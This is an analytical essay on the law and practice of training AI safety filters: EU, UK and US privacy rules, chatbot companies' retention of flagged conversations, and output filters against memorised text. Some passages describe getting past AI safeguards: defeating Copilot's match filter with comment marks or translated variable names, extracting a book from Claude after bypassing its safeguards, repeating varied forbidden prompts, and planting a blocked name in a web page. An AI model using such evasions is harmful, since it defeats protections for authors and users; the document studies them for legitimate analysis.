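The GDPR also presumes that scientific research is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, if the researchers have proper safeguards. Its preamble describes research broadly, including privately funded work. The presumption probably covers a one-off study of how harassment spreads but not routine retraining of a commercial filter.

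### Sensitive data

The GDPR generally bans the use of data that reveals someone's race, religion, politics, health or sexuality, among other things. Having a legitimate interest in using the data does not lift this ban. Harassers often attack people for exactly these characteristics, so the examples most useful for training a safety filter are often hard to use lawfully.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole collection, even if only one item is sensitive. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, so it does not cover a message in which a harasser reveals that a colleague is gay. Another exception covers uses for reasons of substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides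 for them.

Without such a law or explicit consent, the company would have to remove the sensitive messages. The classifier would then learn about insults in general, but its training data would contain little racist or homophobic abuse.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening this ban for AI developers as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. As of 1 July 2026, the package still had to go through the EU's legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The Commission's version would allow sensitive data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to keep it out. This would help a company training a general chatbot on web pages more than one building a harassment classifier, which would collect sensitive messages on purpose.

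### The exception for correcting bias

The EU's AI Act provides one of the laws that the public-interest exception requires. Its original Article 10(5) let developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only in "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A harassment filter is probably not high-risk, so the original article did not help the social app.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 4a extends the permission to developers of every other AI system and model, and to the organisations that use them. It kept the conditions:

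- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- No outside party receives the data or gains access to it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
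- Its records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The Commission originally proposed requiring only that the data be "necessary". The EU's data protection bodies objected in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that they wanted the use to remain "strictly necessary", with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The adopted text largely meets these demands. It restores "strictly" and, outside high-risk systems, covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

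The social app could now check whether its classifier wrongly flags harmless messages from gay users more often than those from other users. If the false-alarm rates were actually 2% and 1%, the company would need about 2,300 harmless messages from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to know which users are gay, which is itself sensitive information.

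The amended Act effectively names training for high-risk systems, because it applies the Article 4a conditions to "training, validation and testing data sets". For other systems, the word "correction" implies training, since developers often correct a bias by retraining. That may give the social app a narrow way to train on sensitive messages. If the company found that its classifier missed antisemitic harassment more often than other kinds, it could argue that adding antisemitic examples corrects a bias against Jewish users. The argument is untested, and it works only for a gap the company has already found.

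The conditions also make outside checks difficult. The company could not share the data with an independent auditor, who counts as an outside party, and nobody can repeat the test once the company has deleted the data.

The same regulation gives developers more reason to build filters. It bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. Its preamble suggests content classifiers as one safeguard. The preamble also says the ban on abuse material does not prevent legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence, but it does not itself create a defence.

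### Scanning private messages for abuse

The GDPR grounds are not enough for private messages. The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids companies from storing or monitoring people's communications without the consent of the users concerned, unless a law makes an exception. In December 2020 this rule began to apply to webmail and messaging apps, many of which were already scanning for child abuse. EU lawmakers passed a temporary exception in 2021 to let the scanning continue.

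The EU has no such exception for harassment. Unless a national law permits it, the social app would need consent to sample private chats at random, even if it passed the legitimate-interests test. It has a better case for using messages that recipients reported, because someone in the conversation chose to share them.

The current version, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lets platforms scan for known and new child abuse images and for attempts to groom children, but not in audio or end-to-end encrypted messages. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the platform reports it. The rule lifts only the ePrivacy ban, so platforms still need a legal basis under the GDPR and must publish which one they use.

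When a platform finds suspected abuse, it may store the data "solely for the purposes of" reporting the abuse, blocking the user, computing a hash, dealing with the user's complaint or appeal, and answering requests from the authorities. The platform must delete the data once it is no longer strictly necessary for these purposes, and within 12 months at the latest. If the platform finds nothing suspicious, it must delete the data immediately.

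Training is not on that list. Hashing is, so lawmakers evidently thought about how platforms might use one discovery to make others, and it is hard to argue that they forgot classifiers. The best counter-argument is that platforms must keep their error rates as low as possible, which is difficult if they cannot learn from mistakes. But a platform can act on that duty in other ways, such as counting false alarms, raising the score at which the software flags a message, or buying a better classifier.

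Updating the classifier during the scan and keeping no data would not work well as a way around the storage limits, because the classifier needs a correct label, which a reviewer supplies only later. The scan must also be strictly necessary for the "use" of detection technology, a word that does not naturally describe building it.

In effect, platforms may run a classifier on Europeans' private messages but are probably not allowed to train one on the messages it flags. This restriction matters most for detecting grooming. Police and hotlines hold large collections of abuse images, but a developer would have more trouble finding real conversations between groomers and children.

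### The lapse and the revival

The 2021 exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission proposed a two-year extension. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* records a narrower counter-proposal that would have ended the exception in August 2027. Platforms could have looked for new images or grooming only after a specific report, such as one from a user or an authority, so they could not have run a classifier for new images across everyone's messages.

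According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*, Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March, and the exception lapsed. On 4 April, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway and blamed the EU for the legal uncertainty, according to Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. Tar (2026), in *As platforms escape EU legal limbo over CSAM rules, uncertainty still lurks*, says companies took different approaches during the gap, so other platforms may have been more cautious.

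The Council, which represents the member states, revived the proposal in July. Parliament had wanted courts to approve scanning, but Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that Parliament now accepted this would be hard to impose and asked only for an exemption for encrypted messages. The new rule includes that exemption, was in place by early August and runs until 3 April 2028. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes mass scanning, still called the vote a triumph in *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* (2026), partly because of the protection for encryption.

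### The permanent regulation and the EU Centre

EU lawmakers have been negotiating a permanent regulation since 2022. They have provisionally excluded encrypted messages, but still disagree about what platforms may look for in unencrypted ones. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a leaked German cable from 18 November. At least nine governments wanted platforms to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to let them search only specific users, with prior approval, and only for known images.

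The outcome will largely decide whether platforms need classifiers for private messages. Hash matching is enough for known images, so under Parliament's version platforms would have little reason to train anything on private messages. If the governments prevail, platforms will need classifiers and will have to find data to train them.

Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Council was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators. The governments' ambassadors were due to vote on a new negotiating mandate on 2 December, with the next talks scheduled for 8 December. Breyer (2026) writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed a letter against the plans.

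Negotiators have agreed on the tasks of a new EU Centre against child sexual abuse. Rudl (2026) explains in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the Centre is meant to search public websites and social media for known and new abuse images. It would need a classifier to find the new ones, so it could become an important source of training data or developer of classifiers.

The drafts point more towards the second. Under the Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), a negotiating text from February, the Centre would make digital identifiers from material that national authorities have confirmed as abuse. Platforms would receive identifiers, but only the Centre's authorised staff and auditors would have general access to its databases. The databases would include platforms' reports and the Centre's decisions on which were unfounded. Together, these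 reports and decisions are close to a labelled training set, but the database rules do not provide for giving them to developers.

The Centre might help them in other ways. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have had it offer platforms detection software free of charge. A 2025 draft from the Council of the EU would have required high-risk services to help develop detection technology in cooperation with the Centre. But a duty to help would not necessarily let a platform keep users' messages for training. The wording in a Council of the EU note from May 2026 ties the storage of content to a list of measures and to complaints. (Europol has a separate power to train tools on police data.)

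### Britain's recognised legitimate interests

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing or detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A company that uses data for one of these purposes does not have to weigh its interest against the users' interests, but it still has to show that it needs the data.

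Everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable, so a classifier that protects children from harassment would fit the list well, as would one that detects criminal threats. A classifier for rude but lawful messages between adults would not fit, so its developer would have to do the ordinary balancing test. The Act does not mention training and covers it by implication at best. A company has to argue that building a detector is necessary for detecting crime, much as it would under the criminal defence for handling abuse images.

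British law is also more permissive about sensitive data. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a company may use it to detect unlawful acts if asking for consent would prejudice that purpose. That condition was written for investigations and fits training badly, since asking thousands of people for permission to train a filter would rarely tip off a suspect. Another condition, for safeguarding children and adults at risk, fits better. It applies when a company cannot reasonably be expected to get consent, and it covers protecting a type of person as well as a particular individual.

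### The American exemptions

About twenty US states have general privacy laws. Most let companies use ordinary data until a person opts out, but require consent for sensitive data. The exemptions in these laws matter mainly when the data is sensitive or a user has asked the company to delete it.

Virginia's law, which many other states copied, does not restrict a company's ability to prevent or detect security incidents, fraud, "harassment" or "any illegal activity". This exemption fits the social app very closely, but it does not specify whether it covers training. Another exemption in the same law covers internal research to "develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology", which clearly implies training a model, whether or not the model is for safety. The company must prove that it qualifies for an exemption and may use only as much data as is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

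California's exemption for "security and integrity" covers malicious or illegal actions and people's physical safety. It does not mention harassment, and it also leaves open whether training is covered.

The federal children's privacy rule is much stricter. It generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects data from a child under 13. The rule has exceptions for protecting a child's safety and a website's security, but these cover little more than names and contact details, so they would not let a company collect the messages a classifier needs.

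When the Federal Trade Commission amended its children's privacy rule in 2025, it said that giving children's data to another company to train AI is not integral to an online service and so needs separate parental consent. It made no exception for safety filters. It is less certain how the rule applies to a company that trains its own filter on data it already holds. The company may not keep the data indefinitely. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the government accused it of keeping children's voice recordings, which it had used to improve its speech recognition.

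The health-privacy rule issued under HIPAA, a 1996 law, generally bars hospitals, insurers and their contractors from using patient records for unrelated purposes without permission. But a hospital may use the records to create de-identified data, even if someone else will use it. It can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, or have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. A contractor can do the same if its agreement with the hospital allows it.

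The rule explicitly mentions creating de-identified data but leaves open whether training is allowed. Once data is properly de-identified, the rule no longer applies, so a developer can train on it freely. This could help someone building a filter that recognises suicidal messages, since a hospital's crisis line has many examples. However, free text is hard to de-identify because a patient may mention an unusual job or a local accident that identifies them.

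The exemption is less useful for a filter that stops a chatbot from repeating memorised medical records. Such a filter has to recognise names, dates and record numbers, which the hospital has removed. A developer could insert invented details, but would still need real records to find out how many leaks the filter misses.

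## What do AI companies keep for safety after a user opts out?

A chatbot company has less need for a hospital's records because its users write to it about suicide, drugs and weapons every day. Users of the main chatbots can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but the company's software still scans those conversations for violations of its rules. When the software flags a conversation, the company may keep it for longer, let staff read it and sometimes train a model on it anyway. In Europe, the companies mostly rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for this, so they do not ask for consent.

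### How Anthropic words its exception

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used to train on consumers' conversations only if they agreed. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on these conversations unless users refused (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). The pop-up that asked users to decide had the training switch already turned on, according to Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. To refuse, users turn off a setting called "Help improve Claude".

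Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, "Even if you opt out, we will use Materials for model training" if the user sends feedback or if a conversation is "flagged for safety review to improve our ability to detect harmful content", enforce the company's policies or advance its safety research. "Materials" means the user's prompts and Claude's answers. The privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, archived by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, has almost the same exception. ConductAtlas reports that a version dated 10 September kept the exception and mainly changed the rules for Korean users.

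The wording is ambiguous. Anthropic may mean that it will train on flagged conversations only for the purposes it lists. But the list could instead explain why it reviews conversations, which would leave the training without a stated limit. The first reading is more natural, since it would be odd for an exception to list purposes that limit nothing. Even then, "safety research" is broad enough to include teaching Claude to refuse scammers, which also changes the main model.

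Anthropic has described the exception more narrowly elsewhere. Its *Privacy Policy* (2024) referred to training models for its Trust and Safety team, and the February 2025 version used similar wording. An undated help page, *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, still refers to "training models for use by our Safeguards team". That would cover a classifier that looks for scams, but not a new version of Claude for the public. However, not all of the team's models are classifiers. Under the July policy, Anthropic may use flagged content to train both "classification and generative models" for internal safety work. A generative model could, for example, write imitation scam messages for testing a filter.

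Anthropic's undated notice on model training has the broadest wording. It lists flagged conversations as a source of training data, alongside web pages and purchased datasets, and allows the company to use personal information from any of these sources at every stage of training. These stages include pre-training, in which a model learns language and general facts. The notice calls the resulting models "general-purpose models" and lets Anthropic reuse the same material to train newer ones. Read literally, the notice would allow Anthropic to train the main Claude model on flagged conversations, but it is not evidence that Anthropic has done so.

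A user in Europe would have a reasonable argument for holding Anthropic to the help page, because courts there interpret unclear consumer terms in the consumer's favour. Anthropic could answer that the term "safety research" is broad but clear, and that a help page does not replace the contract.

According to Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety software gave them for up to seven. It normally removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. But it may keep any conversation for as long as "necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy", which could be more than two years.

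### OpenAI's promise and Google's 72 hours

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated on 13 March, says that after a user opts out, new conversations "will not be used to train our models". It mentions no exception for flagged conversations.

How much this protects users depends on what "our models" means. In ordinary English, the phrase includes the classifiers OpenAI builds to scan conversations. On that reading, OpenAI has agreed not to train its classifiers on these users' conversations, even dangerous ones. But the company could say it meant only the models that power ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 4 June, separately allows it to use personal data to prevent misuse, "including by monitoring any Content". Training a classifier might fit that purpose, though using one to monitor conversations is different from building it.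 OpenAI could clarify this by adding a sentence about classifiers.

OpenAI's staff can still read a conversation after a user opts out. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated on 4 May, explains that the company uses classifiers, reasoning models and hash matching to find possible violations, which people may then review. An undated OpenAI help page lists four reasons authorised staff and contractors may look at conversations, including investigating abuse and improving models. The opt-out applies only to improving models.

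OpenAI sets no fixed period for keeping content or accounts it has banned. It normally deletes conversations within 30 days of a user's request, with exceptions for security and legal obligations, according to its undated *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Following User Deletion Request* records similar exceptions in the terms for users outside Europe. OpenAI may also keep temporary chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

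Google keeps conversations with its chatbot Gemini for up to 72 hours after a user turns off activity tracking, partly to detect abuse, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Privacy Audit February 2026* (2026). It keeps conversations that human annotators have reviewed for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. A user who wants to avoid this has to turn off tracking beforehand.

### Business customers and zero retention

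Some businesses negotiate zero data retention, under which the AI company does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms may need this to keep promises to their own clients. For business customers without such an agreement, Anthropic normally deletes API data within 30 days. It keeps flagged content for up to two years and safety scores for up to seven years, as it does for consumers, according to Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

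On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires customers who use "Mythos-class" models to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. These models include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model, though Fable has extra safeguards, especially for cyber and biological risks. Customers can still have zero retention for other models if they run them in a separate workspace.

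Anthropic stores the conversations for 30 days because, it says, some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt until one gets through, and a filter that judges each one separately could miss the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If the software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic can also keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days.

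Anthropic said it would not use the retained data "to train new Claude models, or for any non-safety-related purpose", according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a forum discussion started by lebovic. This seems to allow training a misuse classifier but not the next Claude. The statement also said the data would be deleted after 30 days "in almost all cases". The exceptions are for flagged content and legal obligations, so one participant went too far in reading the phrase as letting Anthropic keep data for as long as it liked. However, customers do not control what the software flags.

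In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI instead said it would keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The system automatically looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of risk and its severity but does not see the conversation. OpenAI planned to begin introducing the system in September.

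This protects confidentiality better, but it makes the filter harder to improve. Customers can choose to send OpenAI a conversation they think was wrongly flagged, but someone who was planning an attack will not send theirs. OpenAI would therefore learn about false alarms more often than it could confirm correct flags, and it would not learn about attacks the software missed.

Under zero retention, OpenAI keeps only images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them and meet the US reporting requirement.

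| Service | How long flagged content stays | Who may read it | May it train a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer accounts | Up to 2 years, longer if needed for enforcement; scores up to 7 years | Safety reviewers | Yes, even after an opt-out |
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | No fixed period for banned content | Authorised staff and contractors | Not "our models", which may or may not include classifiers |
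| Claude Mythos-class models, business customers who had zero retention | More than 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers | Safety uses only, and no new Claude models |
| OpenAI models with zero retention | Not stored by OpenAI, except suspected child abuse images | No OpenAI staff, except for those images or if the customer shares it | No, unless the customer agrees |

### One wrongly flagged conversation

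Suppose a nurse in Dublin has turned off "Help improve Claude". She is preparing a class on overdoses and asks Claude what dose of a common painkiller would kill an adult and how long symptoms take to appear. Anthropic's software flags the conversation as a possible request for help with self-harm or poisoning.

Anthropic may now keep the conversation for two years and train on it. It first separates the text from her user ID, but it may reconnect the two if it decides to enforce its rules against her. The flag alone triggers the exception, so it would still apply if a reviewer decided that her question was innocent. Training on the question with the correct label would help the classifier avoid wrongly flagging similar questions from nurses, while an incorrect label would make that mistake more likely.

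Anthropic could keep a user's safety score for five years after deleting the conversation. During that time, anyone who consulted the score could no longer check whether it had been fair.

The exception doesn't require Anthropic to tell a user that her conversation was flagged. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include any score attached to her account. Under the July policy, Anthropic has a month to respond and can take up to two more if the request is complex. It might say that it can no longer find her conversation in a training set without names, but that would be hard to reconcile with its power to re-identify flagged conversations for enforcement.

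She can also object to the processing or ask Anthropic to delete the data. The company warns that these rights are "limited" and that requests about training data are complex. But it would struggle to find compelling grounds to override her objection, especially after a reviewer had cleared her question. She could also cite the help page on storage, where Anthropic promises not to train future models on conversations that users delete and does not repeat the safety exception. But deletion would not change a model Anthropic had already trained.

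If the nurse had described a real patient, the conversation would also contain that patient's health information. The patient would have had no chance to opt out, and legitimate interests alone do not permit the use of health data in the EU. Anthropic's terms make the nurse responsible for having the right to submit such details, but this gives the patient no more control.

Losing the account would affect her more directly. Anthropic says it does not use automated means alone to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so she could ask whether a person had reviewed the ban. The company might not regard losing access to a chatbot as significant, however.

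ChatGPT users can appeal too. In Britain, OpenAI aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days. The forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* describes how OpenAI closed a cybersecurity recruiter's account after they pasted in the résumés of candidates for jobs testing computer security. According to the post, OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal with a standard message and refused to consider another. The recruiter concluded that nobody had read the appeal, but a person could have reviewed it and still sent a standard reply.

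In another post, *Banned with no communication/transparency even after implementing moderation endpoint*, a developer reports learning of a ban only by checking error logs, after OpenAI's website showed a blank page. These are the users' own descriptions, and they do not show how often such mistakes happen.

### Should abusers be able to opt out?

*Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (MacRumors, 2025) reports that when Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it said the new training policy would strengthen safeguards against scams and abuse. If users could withdraw flagged conversations from training, people planning abuse would have the most reason to do so. For example, if the people behind 900 of 1,000 fraud attempts opted out, a filter trained only on the remaining conversations would have 100 attempts to learn from, probably by the less careful fraudsters.

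But an exception for flagged conversations also covers some honest ones. Suppose 20% of the honest conversations come from users who have opted out, and the software catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest conversations. Among users who opted out, it would flag 810 attempts at fraud and about 2,000 honest conversations. About 70% of the conversations the company used despite an opt-out would have nothing to do with fraud. Human review could remove many of them from the training set, but staff would have to read conversations that people had tried to keep private.

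Critics also have a good case that users get too little notice. Turning off "Help improve Claude" sounds like a complete refusal. Anthropic tells consumers in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), its summary of the July 2026 changes, that "you can control whether your conversations are used to improve Anthropic's AI models". The summary does not mention flagged conversations, although the policy itself does. A novelist who researches a poisoning may learn of the exception only after relying on the setting. People who discover it that way may stop asking about medicine, crime or their own distress, which would make the chatbot less useful to them and leave the filter with fewer innocent examples.

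The companies' argument justifies training a detector on confirmed abuse, even when the abuser has opted out, but not training a more capable general model on the same conversations. A company could prohibit such general training without weakening its detector. Anthropic did so for the business data it began storing in June 2026, but its consumer terms contain no such limit.

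## May a filter hold protected text in order to block it?

Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on, including song lyrics, pages of novels, phone numbers and passwords, and may repeat it when given the right prompt. To prevent this, a chatbot company can compare each output with a store of protected passages and block close matches. The company must keep those passages, or something computed from them, for as long as the filter runs.

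### How the matching works

The simplest way for a filter to store protected text is to keep a copy of it. Software splits both the protected text and the model's answer into overlapping runs of, say, ten words and looks for runs that appear in both. If someone steals the stored copy, they can read the protected text.

A store of fingerprints takes less space. The software puts each ten-word run through a hash function, much as platforms do with known abuse images, and keeps only the numbers. Someone who has the list of numbers and knows a novel's first nine words may be able to recover the rest, even though the text can't be read directly from the list. They try every word in a dictionary as the tenth, see which one produces a number on the list, and move along by one word. With a 50,000-word dictionary and a 100,000-word novel, that takes about five billion tries, which an ordinary computer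 could make in under an hour. Mixing a key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, is smaller still. It is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a passage, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To check a new passage, the software looks up that passage's positions. If any of those bits is still zero, the passage is definitely not in the store. If all are one, it probably is, though other passages may have set the same bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an exact copy but sometimes reports a false match.

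The chance of a false match, *p*, depends on the number of bits *m*, the number of passages *n* and the number of hash functions *k*. After all the passages have gone in, about exp(−*kn*/*m*) of the bits are still zero, so the chance that a new passage finds only ones is

*p* = (1 − exp(−*kn*/*m*))ᵏ.

This is lowest when half the bits are ones, which happens when *k* = (*m*/*n*) ln 2. Solving for the size gives

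*m* = −*n* ln(*p*) / (ln 2)².

For a billion passages and a 1% false-match rate, *m* is about 9.6 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes, with seven hash functions. The same passages would take up roughly 60 gigabytes as text.

A 1% false-match rate is too high for most chatbots, however. A 500-word answer contains 491 overlapping ten-word runs, so at that rate about 99% of answers with no protected text will have at least one false match. At a rate of one in a million, only about 0.05% of them will have one, and the filter grows to 3.6 gigabytes, which still fits in a laptop's memory.

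In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter of this kind for the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. The filter stored runs of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). It took up 40.5 gigabytes when it held every run, and 1.6 gigabytes when it held only runs that occurred more than once, which models are most likely to memorise. As the model generated text, the software checked each token and made the model choose another if that token would complete a stored run. A false match does little harm, because the answer continues with slightly different wording.

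A company cannot safely delete a passage from an ordinary Bloom filter, because resetting that passage's bits to zero could also erase other passages. If a publisher or a private person wants something removed, the company usually has to rebuild the filter from the remaining text or its hashes. It would need the text itself to switch from ten-word runs to eight-word ones. So a company may have practical reasons to keep the protected text even when the working filter does not contain it.

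### Why near-copies get through

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues tested it with a famous function from the video game *Quake*. Copilot stopped when they typed the function's usual opening, but it produced the whole function when they put a comment mark in front of each line. It also produced a slightly altered version when they translated the variable names into French.

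Their own filter guaranteed that no stored run would appear, but models still produced passages that a reader would consider nearly identical to the originals. A model blocked from using the exact wording would misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and". When the researchers counted near-copies from unfiltered models with a similarity score, they found up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching had. They warned that the score might also count some passages that people would not consider copies.

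A 100-word passage has 91 runs of ten words. Changing one word in the middle breaks only ten of them, so a filter that looks for ten-word runs would still find 81 matches. Changing every tenth word breaks all 91, although 90 of the 100 words stay the same. A filter that looked for five-word runs would catch this version, but it would also flag many common phrases.

Research since 2022 has shown that models can memorise very long passages. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, though not most of the books they tested. An output filter is little help with a downloadable model, because people who run it on their own computers can leave the filter out.

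*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes similar tests on commercial chatbots. Earlier work often counted a passage as memorised if 50 tokens in a row matched, but over a whole chapter a few small differences can hide an obvious copy. The researchers instead looked for blocks of identical text, joined those separated by small gaps, discarded the short ones and counted the identical words in the rest. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book after they bypassed its safeguards. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), training leading models to expand plot summaries also made them recite long passages from books that were not in the extra training data.

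Near-copies also matter legally, because copyright protects more than exact wording. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a law article, argues that the near-verbatim passages researchers have extracted are similar enough to infringe.

A filter can look for identical words or for similar meaning, and *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark for copyright defences, uses both approaches. It counts a literal leak when an answer reproduces more than half of a reference passage word for word. For looser copies, it converts the answer and the passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the lists agree. It sets the threshold for agreement using unrelated text, at a significance level of one in a thousand. The word-for-word test identifies severe leaks but is too lenient to use as a legal standard, since an answer that copied 40% of a song would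 pass and could easily include the whole chorus.

Comparing meanings also requires the company to store more data. If each list has 1,000 four-byte numbers, a billion passages need four terabytes, more than 3,000 times the size of the Bloom filter. The lists also reveal more about the text, because people can sometimes reconstruct a short text from its list. A filter that catches paraphrases is therefore closer to a copy of the protected text than one that catches only exact matches.

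### Names, passwords and keys

If someone wants a chatbot to stop talking about them and the company erases their name everywhere, its filter can no longer recognise the name when the model produces it. Direct marketers faced the same problem long before chatbots, and kept suppression lists of people who had asked not to hear from them. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office advises marketers to keep just enough information to respect the request, because a firm that deleted everything might add the same person again from the next list it bought.

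Hashing protects names less than it protects novels. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can quickly hash them all and check which are on the list. Names are even easier to guess. A secret key keeps outsiders from doing this, but the company that has the key can still look anyone up, so for the company the list is still personal data under the GDPR. The company needs a legal ground for keeping it, and could argue that it has no other way to honour the person's request.

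In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and restored the name.

The episode showed several weaknesses of name filters. Hood's name is common, and the filter stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone who shared it. Users could find out who was on the list by trying names, which drew attention to people who probably wanted less of it. Someone could also stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page by hiding a blocked name in it. To block only one Brian Hood, OpenAI would have to store something that distinguishes him from the others, such as his town or his job. A more precise filter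 therefore has to hold more personal data about the person it protects.

Have I Been Pwned, a service that collects leaked passwords, lets a website check whether a customer has chosen one of them without disclosing the customer's password to the service. The website hashes the password and sends only the first five characters of the hash. The service returns every hash on its list that starts with those characters, and the website looks for a match itself. There are 1,048,576 possible beginnings, so a reply from a list of a billion passwords contains about 950 hashes on average, and the service does not learn which one, if any, matches the customer's password. A chatbot company could screen its model's outputs in the same way without holding the list, although someone would still have to collect the stolen passwords.

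The law is less strict about stolen credentials and personal data than about abuse images, because liability usually depends on the person's purpose. The main US federal offence of possessing stolen access credentials requires an intent to defraud, which a security researcher does not have. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it, but people have a defence if they can prove that obtaining it was necessary to prevent or detect crime.

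Detectors for leaked access keys often need no real keys. Many of Amazon's key identifiers consist of AKIA followed by 16 characters, and GitHub's newer tokens have a recognisable prefix and end with a checksum that software can verify. A developer can write a rule for each format, test it on invented keys, and ask the issuer whether a suspected key is real. Passwords have no such format, so "sunshine1" could be a password or a username. A developer needs either a list of leaked passwords or a classifier that judges from the surrounding text to detect them.

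### Filter copies and American copyright law

The closest American precedent is *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), in which four high-school students sued the company behind Turnitin, which detects plagiarism by comparing new essays with an archive of old ones. Their schools required them to submit their work through Turnitin. The company archived their essays even though the students had written on them that they did not want this.

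A federal appeals court ruled that this was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It found that the company used the essays for a new purpose, detecting plagiarism, that had nothing to do with what they expressed. The company kept whole essays, but it needed them to make comparisons. The students argued that the archive could stop them from selling their work to other students. The court replied that the archive only reduced demand from buyers who wanted to pass the essays off as their own, and did not compete with the essays themselves.

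Most of the reasoning in the Turnitin ruling fits an output filter. A company that stores a novel to block copies of it uses the book for detection, needs the whole text, and protects the author's sales. The students' refusal did not defeat fair use, so an author's refusal might not either. But the ruling binds federal courts in only five states. The beneficiaries also differ, because Turnitin's archive mainly served schools, while a chatbot company's filter protects a product that may compete with the author.

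*Bartz v. Anthropic* came close to addressing filters directly. Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. In its *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a federal district court in California noted that Anthropic filtered prompts and answers with software placed between the model and its users. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. The court held that the training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.

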